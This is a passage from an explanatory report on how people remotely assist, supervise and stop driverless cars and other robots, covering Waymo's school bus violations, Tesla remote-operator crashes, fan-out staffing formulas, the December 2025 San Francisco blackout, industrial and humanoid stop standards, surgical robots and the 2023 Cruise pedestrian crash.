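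The law makes drivers wait because children near a bus may be hard to see until they are already in the road. Good sensors reduce that risk but don't remove it, even if Waymo's car would probably have braked for a child who stepped into view.

### A wider fault in the software

Waymo had already traced an earlier run of school bus incidents to its software. Its cars are supposed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a release widely installed in mid-September 2025 had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way.

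The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and continued before the school bus had pulled in its stop arm. By mid-November, Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Waymo's explanation of the fault doesn't involve remote staff.

Waymo installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, so the car on East Oltorf Street should have had the repaired software. Its illegal pass also had a different cause from the fault in the recall. The car stayed behind the line of the bus until an assistant told it, in effect, that there was no reason to wait.

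The Austin school district questioned the repair early on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. According to the district's letter, quoted in School Bus Fleet, those five followed a reassurance from Waymo dated 5 November. Installation began only that day, so some cars may still have been running the old version.

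NHTSA had also asked about the assistants before the wrong answer in January. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked for the criteria that the software or remote staff used to decide whether a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus, and for video of any remote assistance during the incidents.

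On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Austin's schools had documented 19 school bus violations and Atlanta's had documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

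Most of the incidents happened after the repair, which is worrying but doesn't prove that the repair did nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and much more time has passed since then. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). A fairer test would compare incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the repair. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

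The Michigan assistant's error explains only one incident. Waymo attributed the autumn cases to the software, and NHTSA is investigating the causes of the later ones. Even an assistant who made no mistakes could not have helped a car that drove on without requesting help. Human drivers in Austin break the same law far more often, and the district reported thousands of violations in the school year, but they also drive far more cars.

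### When Tesla's staff took the wheel

Two Tesla crashes in Austin show how remote driving can fail. Each car had a safety monitor, a person who oversees the car from inside it. In July 2025, the software did not move one car forward, so the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

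The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, as Electrek reported in *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. A car had stopped at the end of a dead-end residential road. While a remote operator was recovering it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla reported property damage but no injuries.

In each case the software had stopped or got stuck, and the person who took over hit a stationary object. Companies do not file crash reports for uneventful recoveries, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision does not show how safe remote driving is. Without the number of successful interventions, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate. Tesla's letter to Markey in March 2026 did not answer a question about crashes involving remote staff, although two had already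 happened. The public learned the details only when Tesla stopped withholding its crash narratives that May.

The speed limit probably kept the damage small. A car at 9 mph has about 20 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 2 mph, so a lower limit would reduce damage further, but it would not prevent every collision, such as the one with the stump. A person at the scene might have found the stump by walking around the car first, which a remote operator cannot do.

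### A fast connection and a slow understanding

A remote driver depends on a continuous exchange of pictures and commands, so even a short network delay matters. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and almost nine metres at 65 mph. This is a good reason to limit remote driving to very low speeds.

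The same threshold does not apply to remote assistance. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for advice, but it treats the differences between companies as evidence of serious risk. The office correctly notes that each company has in effect set its own limit and that some declined to give a figure. May Mobility's delay could reach 500 milliseconds at worst, several times its usual level. Delayed images are a problem if the scene has changed since the car sent them, but a fraction of a second will rarely matter when a stationary car requests help with a stationary bus.

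A remote assistant usually needs much longer to understand the scene than the connection needs to carry the picture and the answer. By Waymo's median figures, sending a picture and returning an answer takes about 0.3 seconds for a centre in the United States and 0.5 seconds for one abroad. If the assistant spends five seconds looking and deciding, the totals are 5.3 and 5.5 seconds. A child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 0.3 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds, and seven metres in the five seconds the assistant takes.

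The assistant has to build up what psychologists call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 model divides this into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Noticing a red lamp is the first level, recognising it as a signal to stop is the second, and expecting a child to cross is the third.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how long the first stages take. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway-style traffic, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, on a monitor. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Placements improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. The study concerned drivers taking over from automation,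 but the task was much like a remote assistant's because participants started with an unfamiliar scene on a screen.

Remote assistants can answer many questions without a full picture of the traffic. An assistant can recognise an empty bag in a second or two without knowing how fast the cars behind it are moving, but needs to know much more to decide whether to send a car into the oncoming lane. The "matter of seconds" in Waymo's letter is an average over its requests, so it may combine quick answers to easy questions with answers to hard questions given too soon. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, which can conflict when a scene takes longer than usual to understand.

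Remote staff also have less information than a driver. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators of autonomous vehicles* (Mutzenich et al., 2021) argues that theories developed for people inside a vehicle do not cover the problems of working outside it. A remote operator cannot feel the car move and has to work out what is happening on the road from a video feed. Better interfaces can restore some of the missing information. Zoox says its tool carries sound and shows staff what the vehicle detects and its planned actions. A recording of the few seconds before a request could also help, because a still image may catch a flashing lamp while it is off.

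### Overseas staff and driving licences

Markey's office particularly criticises Waymo for employing assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce. None of the other six companies uses overseas staff. The office objects to the longer delay, the possible effect of foreign law on data security, and the requirement that these assistants hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Motional also has a few staff without a US licence, but only because a disability prevents them from getting one.

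Waymo says that a signal's route through the network affects delay more than distance does, and that its two American centres, over 1,000 miles apart, have the same delay. By its own figures, the delay is still two-thirds longer for centres abroad. But the extra tenth of a second each way is a weak objection to using those centres to advise a car that is driving itself.

The argument about licences is stronger, because assistants sometimes interpret local traffic rules. Waymo trains its overseas staff in those rules, tests them for each type of request, and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. California already sets training requirements for remote staff, and Zoox says it meets them. But a licence shows only that someone once knew the rules, and they could still misread a particular image.

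Markey's office asked whether the assistant in the school bus incident had an American licence, and whether a slow connection had sent outdated information. The assistant was in Michigan, so the overseas policy did not cause the error. A delay is possible, but an ordinary one probably wouldn't explain the assistant's answer, because the bus was still displaying its signals when the car passed. The incident doesn't show that overseas assistants are as accurate as American ones. Comparing the two groups' error rates on the same types of request would test that, and Waymo should have the data because it logs every interaction.

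### Is advice a kind of driving?

The companies say their software drives throughout and evaluates any advice before acting on it. Waymo adds that its cars avoid imminent collisions without help from remote assistants. Zoox is the firmest, writing that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Markey's office says all seven companies gave a similar assurance, but Tesla's published letter describes a "safety envelope" that limits remote commands rather than an ability to reject bad advice.

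This arrangement works better than remote driving when the connection is lost, and a mistaken path may not cause a crash if the vehicle's sensors detect an obstacle in it. Motional told Markey that its remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or a near miss.

Koopman argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that what matters is whether a remote person's decision can hurt someone, not whether that person has a steering wheel. Assistants may have to interpret a traffic signal, decide whether a shape is a person, or judge whether a car can safely move after a collision. In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car, though there were no reports of injuries.

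Koopman also stresses that the car has to detect when it should wait for a response. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco alerted its remote centre after hitting a pedestrian, but began to pull over without waiting for a response and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. In Austin the car did wait, but the remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Remote assistance works only if the car detects when it needs help and the person helping it responds correctly.

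The school bus case supports Koopman's main point, since the car acted on bad advice about what a signal meant. But one error is not enough to tell whether remote assistance makes the fleet more dangerous overall. Assistants may have correctly told many other cars to wait behind school buses, and correct answers do not lead to investigations.

The case also supports part of the industry's position. Waymo's software, not its remote staff, caused the fault behind the 2025 recall, and the software still made the final decision in January. This defence is awkward for a company, because if the software is always in charge, accepting a wrong answer from remote staff is also a software failure.

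Koopman reaches much the same conclusion. He would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its software acts on bad advice, and would let it transfer that responsibility only by giving a qualified person full control. He strongly opposes blaming remote assistants for a system that someone else designed. He also expects competition to push companies to hire cheaper, less skilled remote staff if the law continues to treat their work as harmless advice. Waymo already tests its assistants, withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake, and retrains them every six months. These precautions are sensible, and they suggest that the assistants' work affects safety.

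## How many machines can one person supervise?

Remote staff save a company money only if each person can cover several vehicles. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without leaving any waiting. Researchers at Brigham Young University worked out a simple formula for fan-out in the early 2000s, and designers still use it to choose fleet sizes.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long a robot can do without attention. A robot left alone becomes less effective over time, for example because it reaches an obstacle and stops. Its neglect time is how long it keeps working above some acceptable minimum. Its interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Each robot repeats this cycle and occupies the operator only during the interaction, so the number of robots that fit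 into one cycle is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The extra one is the robot the operator is helping while the others run. If a robot runs for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise 30 ÷ 1 + 1 = 31 robots. In rain and on crowded pavements, the same robot may run for only five minutes and need two minutes of help. Fan-out is then 5 ÷ 2 + 1 = 3.5, so the 31 robots need nine operators.

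Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, depends at least as much on the robot and its surroundings as on the person. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people search simulated mazes with robots of differing ability. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way round. With the robots that could plan, the average rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles.

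A higher fan-out isn't always better. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. In the same experiments, people kept 4.4 robots moving at the lowest speed but only 1.6 at five times that speed. Multiplying the number of robots by their speed suggests that the faster robots still covered nearly twice as much ground in total.

### Waiting and switching

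An operator with exactly 31 robots has no spare time at all, so the formula works only if the robots need help strictly in turn. Real requests bunch together. The table shows what happens if neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages of 30 minutes and one minute, using a standard queueing model:

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
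|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 23 seconds |
| 20 | 62% | 1.3 minutes |
| 31 | 89% | 4 minutes |

On the bad day, when each robot works alone for five minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the robots in a team of ten would wait an average of 13 minutes for that help, even though a team that size looks manageable for one person.

An operator's average workload can hide times when several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, estimated how busy one operator would be with ten robots, using measurements from single robots learning tasks such as handling a test tube. The operator would be busy 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. At 31%, if the robots failed independently, roughly a quarter of alerts would come while another robot already needed help.

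Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling or working out its situation, solving the problem and entering the command. They expected choosing and switching between robots to take longer as the number of robots grew. If switching adds 30 seconds to the one-minute interaction, fan-out falls from 31 to 21. A remote assistant who has never seen the street may take longer to understand the scene than to answer the question.

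Crandall and Cummings tested these ideas on 12 people in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007). Each person had eight minutes to send two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze, collect objects and get every robot out before the maze "blew up". To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for analysing a robot's camera images.

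People collected more objects as their teams grew to six robots, but not beyond that. With six or eight robots, they also left more robots behind in the maze. The best team size was between four and six, depending on how heavily losing a robot was weighted against collecting an object. Each interaction took about as long in large teams as in small ones, but people with larger teams were worse at choosing which robot to help next.

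The formula did not reliably predict the best team size. People with only two robots kept interrupting the robots to adjust their routes, which shortened the measured neglect times and made fan-out look low. Estimates from the larger teams were closer. Crandall and Cummings also tried a version that adds waiting time to interaction time. Its estimates were steadier but too low. In the 31-robot example, adding the four-minute wait cuts the estimate to 30 ÷ (1 + 4) + 1 = 7. A company could reasonably use the original formula as an upper limit, but would still have to test real teams.

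### Keeping track of a growing fleet

A person can keep a fleet productive while losing track of its safety. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional city. Each drone needed an average of 25 seconds of attention about every 263 seconds, so the researchers' version of the formula gave a fan-out of 10.6. They tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, pausing each seven-minute session three times to ask the pilots what was happening.

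| Drones | Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Inspection points covered per drone | Points covered in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

Judged by output, the formula did well, since ten drones were almost as productive per drone as five. But most of the loss of safety awareness had already happened at ten drones. The fall in productivity at 15 drones may not reflect the pilots' performance, because there were only 532 points to inspect and the drones were running out of work. There were too few pilots for small differences to mean much, but the drop in awareness between five and ten drones is large.

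With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to finish buildings sooner, but with 15 they mostly left the software alone and responded to alerts. A pilot who only responds to alerts will probably miss a failure that doesn't trigger one. One licensed pilot said that in the real world "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it".

Counts of machines per person are hard to compare unless the job is the same. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones when the job was to monitor their condition. Monitoring was only part of the work, so the researchers ran a separate study of managing the missions and cameras.

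For cars, the number of simultaneous requests may matter more than the size of the fleet. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people two minutes to guide one to four simulated cars through roadworks, with all requests arriving at once. Average task load rose from 5.5 out of 20 with one car to 9.5 with four. People also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. The participants were beginners with a short deadline, so trained staff would probably do better, but the researchers themselves found four requests highly demanding in pilot tests.

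The interface made a large difference. Participants missed the most requests when they had to draw the car's path with a mouse, and the gap between interfaces widened sharply with four cars. They did best when they chose from paths the software suggested. Several robotaxi companies use their remote staff in a similar way. Choosing a suggested path raises fan-out by shortening each interaction, but it also gives people less reason to study the road, and their choices could become routine approval.

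### One command for many robots

Military researchers have put one person in charge of far larger groups. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied field exercises at US Army urban training sites, where a single commander directed a swarm of ground and air robots. The final exercise involved over 100 vehicles. According to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, body sensors indicated that the commanders' workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

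This is consistent with the much smaller numbers from the laboratory. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which an operator could command eight to twelve robots, and explains that sending one command to many robots divides the interaction time among them. If a two-minute command serves ten robots, each takes 0.2 minutes of the operator's time, and the bad-day fan-out rises from 3.5 to 5 ÷ 0.2 + 1 = 26.

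The method works when the robots share a task or a problem. It would not normally help a robotaxi company, whose cars get stuck on different streets for different reasons. A person who commands 100 robots as a group is also not necessarily watching each one closely enough to catch its mistakes.

### Delivery, warehouse and home robots

Operators of sidewalk delivery robots can report autonomy as the share of distance the robots travel without human control. This figure is a poor guide to how many people the service needs. Suppose a fleet covers 1,000 kilometres in a day, 99% of it autonomously, and remote staff drive the other ten kilometres. That is 100 interventions if they take over for 100 metres at a time, but 5,000 if they nudge robots two metres past obstacles. A robot that waits three minutes at a kerb for someone to confirm that the road is clear adds nothing to the distance under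 human control. Calculating fan-out requires the number of interventions per hour and the staff time each one takes.

A warehouse robot reaching into a cluttered shelf may need a person only to suggest which object to push aside. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one person guiding four such robots at once. Guiding twenty tasks with a five-minute limit each could take up to 100 minutes one at a time, but no more than 25 minutes four at a time. With four at once, the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often. They waited an average of 15 seconds for human input, which matters little in a warehouse, where a stationary arm blocks nobody's way.

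When a person has to control the machine continuously, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to one. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid robot, Neo, in October 2025, it planned to have staff operate the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned. Each of those chores occupies one person until it is finished, so a company can share staff among homes only when most of its robots are working autonomously or switched off.

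Remote driving of lorries is similar. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that one remote driver for every two lorries kept the average simulated wait under 20 minutes, but losses rose steeply below 0.6 drivers per lorry. Each driver could cover more than one lorry, presumably because lorries also spend time at depots.

### What Waymo's staffing ratio shows

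In February 2026, Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars and reported that its fleet drove over four million miles a week. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time, so they worked a total of 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drove about 340 miles for each of those hours.

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) takes the ratio of agents to cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. The ratio does rule out continuous remote control, since agents dividing their time evenly could give each car only about 1.4 minutes of attention an hour, or somewhat more if they covered only the cars on the road. But it does not show how often the cars request help, which also depends on how long each request takes and how much of the time the agents are busy.

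If staff spend half their time on requests that take 30 seconds each, each person handles 60 an hour, or one for about every six miles driven. If they spend a tenth of their time on requests that take two minutes, each person handles three an hour, or one for about every 113 miles. Both cases fit the published figures, although the first involves 20 times as many requests. The 70 staff also include the team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, so not all of them are available for ordinary requests.

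A large fleet can safely run with fewer staff per car than a small one if its cars' requests for help are independent. Suppose 35 of Waymo's cars need help at a typical moment. Chance alone would move that number up or down by about six, so it would almost never exceed 70. But pooling staff this way does not protect against an event that affects many cars at once. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), which applies queueing theory to driverless taxis, therefore calculates staffing in proportion to the size of a batch of simultaneous requests.

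Enough remote operators for an average day can be too few for an emergency. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. It then considers an emergency that produces 147,000 requests at once. Even with every operator on duty, the last vehicles would wait more than half an hour.

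### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing.

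On an ordinary day, this precaution produces few requests, because few signals are out. During the blackout, cars across the city reached many dark junctions, and Waymo acknowledged in a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive that it could not keep up with their requests for confirmation. Cars that might have crossed safely on their own waited for an answer.

During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* attributes the figure to Waymo data on stoppages. Some accounts give it as the number of cars, such as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which refers to more than 1,500 confused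 robotaxis. But Waymo had only 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, according to Lightsource, so some must have stopped more than once.

If 900 cars had requested help at the same moment, all 70 staff worldwide, going by the February figure, would have needed about 13 minutes to clear the queue, even if they had stopped all other work and spent only one minute on each car. By then, many of the cars would have reached another dark signal.

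The queue also blocked other people from reporting the problem. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency department, later testified that the problems began almost as soon as the power failed, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company remove the cars from the streets.

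Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it had suspended its service, and the fleet was back on the roads by Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025). The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The order to park was a single instruction to the whole fleet, like a swarm commander's. It suited the situation much better than answering cars one at a time, because they all had the same problem. If Waymo had given it earlier, many of the later requests would not have needed to reach its staff.

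The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Firefighters or other emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Stopping is usually safer than driving on when the right action is uncertain, but a car that stops in a traffic lane shifts the risk to other people. The cars would have done much less harm if they had pulled over to wait.

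At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had slowed both its remote staff and its hotline. By then it had begun updating its software to give cars more information about regional power cuts, increased training for the hotline's dispatchers and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. California has since required companies to answer such hotlines within 30 seconds, which will help dispatchers reach someone faster, but that person still needs a way to move the car.

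Reducing the number of requests is more promising than hiring enough staff for the worst day, because staff who could answer a whole city's cars at once would have almost nothing to do the rest of the year. The software update could reduce requests during power cuts, though an earthquake or a mobile network failure might stop the cars for reasons its designers did not foresee. City officials wanted to know how well Waymo could cope, but the company declined to tell them its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would increase its capacity. It had published the worldwide figures two weeks earlier, but those don't show how many people could help San Francisco in an emergency, or how quickly.

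## What happens when someone stops or overrides a machine?

Stopping a machine has its own risks. Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco, for example, caused harm by standing still. The risks depend on what the machine is doing when it is stopped and on what physically supports it afterwards. Engineers have dealt with these risks longest in factories.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical safety of machinery, defines three categories of stop. A robot maker's manual, Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, sets them out for an industrial arm:

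| Category | How the arm stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system cuts power at once | Off |
| 1 | The arm slows under control, then the system cuts power | Off |
| 2 | The arm slows under control | On |

A category 0 stop is the most drastic but not always the safest. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and hit something the path would have avoided. Universal Robots' *Glossary* lists two uses for it: when the robot exceeds a safety limit, and when a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. A controlled stop needs a working controller, so if the controller has failed, cutting the power may be the only way to stop the arm. A category 2 stop suits short interruptions, such as loading a part, but the motors stay powered, so something has to keep checking that the arm is still.

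An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power. The red button on Doosan's robots triggers a category 1 stop unless the customer changes the setting. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* tells customers to use the button as "a complementary protective measure, not as a safeguard". This is because people take time to react. If an arm is moving towards someone at one metre per second, and a colleague takes a second to notice and hit the button, the arm travels a metre before it starts to brake.

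The main protection therefore has to work before anyone presses anything. A protective stop does this with a sensor. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, from a manual by the robot maker ABB, describes a device that detects a person and sends a signal straight to the robot's controller, which stops the arm.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, governs how close people may come and how hard a robot may touch them. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) covered the release of the 2025 edition, the first in 14 years. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the new edition absorbs ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with people, and refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "cobots". The new term makes sense because the danger depends on how a robot is used, including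 whether its gripper holds a sponge or a knife.

One method is to keep a minimum distance between the person and the moving robot. In simplified form,

minimum distance = distance the person walks before the robot stops + distance the robot travels before it stops + a safety margin

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that safety engineers usually assume. The arm is moving towards the person at one metre per second, and the system needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the arm about 0.3, so the system has to trigger the stop when they are 1.1 metres apart, plus the margin. If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second and can then brake in 0.1 seconds, about 0.36 metres is enough. This is why many robots slow down as someone approaches and stop only if the person comes closer.

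The other method allows contact but limits its force. The 2016 specification set a limit of 140 newtons on a trapped hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. These limits matter even when the emergency stop works perfectly, because locked brakes can keep a hand pinned between the robot's arm and a table. Workers therefore also need a way to move the arm without its motors.

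### Robots that fall over

A robot arm bolted to the floor stays up without power, but a humanoid robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints. If someone cuts its power, it may collapse onto the person they were trying to protect. The tip of a rigid 1.7-metre pole that topples from upright hits the floor at about seven metres per second, or 16 mph. A robot whose joints fold would probably land more gently, but it may weigh as much as an adult.

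A category 2 stop leaves the power on, which keeps a balancing robot from falling if its balancing software and motors still work. The robot could also crouch or sit before its power goes off, which is in effect a slow category 1 stop. But crouching takes time and means more movement near the person in danger. If the balancing has failed, neither approach will help, and people are safe only if they are already too far away for the robot to fall on them.

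IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, points out in a report on humanoids that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. BSI describes this gap in its notice of a proposed new standard, ISO 25785-1.

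In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft, and a later draft had yet to go to a wider vote. ISO says the standard covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Novanta, a company in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimated 2027.

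The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid doing chores in someone's home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. ISO plans a second part on integrating the robots it covers into particular workplaces, which would include deciding, for example, how far away people should stand.

### Stopping in the middle of an operation

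A surgeon who stops a robot partway through a cut or a stitch may leave the patient worse off than before the robot started. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli et al., 2025) reports tests of a two-armed robot that removes a gallbladder. One arm grips and stretches the gallbladder while the other cuts it away from the liver. If both arms froze in a living patient, the tissue would stay under tension as the patient breathed. If the gripping arm let go, the surgeon might lose sight of the line to cut. A safe interruption would require further steps, such as withdrawing the cutting tool, and a surgeon ready to finish by hand.

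Oh and colleagues worked on pig livers outside the body, but other teams have operated on living animals. According to *ArthroCut* (2026), a paper on robotic knee surgery, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) worked under supervision and stitched soft tissue in living animals more consistently than human surgeons. The paper also reports that STAR later joined sections of small bowel in pigs through keyhole surgery and could recover when something disturbed its work.

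The surgeons' part in these trials varied. In STAR's first trials on living pigs, which Azad Shademan and colleagues published in 2016, the robot did about 60% of the stitching without help, and people made small adjustments during the rest. In the keyhole trials of 2022, the operator chose one of the plans the software had generated, and the robot carried it out. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their system, SRT-H, had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. One part of its software issues instructions in words and another turns them into movements, so a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking.

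Eight successes out of eight is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. A robot that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The gallbladders also came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and an interruption could not have injured anyone. None of these trials involved human patients. The trials on living pigs were more realistic, but the number of adjustments does not show how safely a surgeon could take over at the worst possible moment.

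### Where should a driverless car stop?

A minimal risk condition is the state a driverless car should reach if it cannot continue its trip. California used to define it as a "low-risk operating condition". The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) now defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The new wording is more accurate, since a car stopped on a railway crossing is stable but not low-risk.

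A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority complained that driverless cars had blocked lanes for anywhere from several minutes to hours. The incidents the public reported were concentrated downtown, at junctions, and on bus, tram and cycle routes. A California State Assembly briefing that describes the complaint also cites research finding that 58% of the crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. Drivers following too closely may have been at fault in some of those, but US regulators investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, over hard braking, and closed the case after Cruise recalled its software.

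Shutting down a vehicle's driving software does not necessarily stop the vehicle. In October 2021, a test vehicle from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down. According to the Assembly's briefing, a diagnostic check had wrongly flagged a trivial rounding discrepancy as an error in the vehicle's location. The shutdown was meant to protect people, but it left the vehicle moving with nothing in control.

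California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to explain how a car will come to a controlled stop after a failure, including by moving a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable". Pulling over is usually sensible, but it means the car has to move again before its final stop.

### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing a junction side by side in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing at the far crosswalk against the signal. She had passed in front of the Cruise car and was in the Nissan's lane when oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

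Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian entered the crosswalk as the car accelerated |
| −4.7 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph |
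| −0.8 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It started to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip made the software start slowing the car |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

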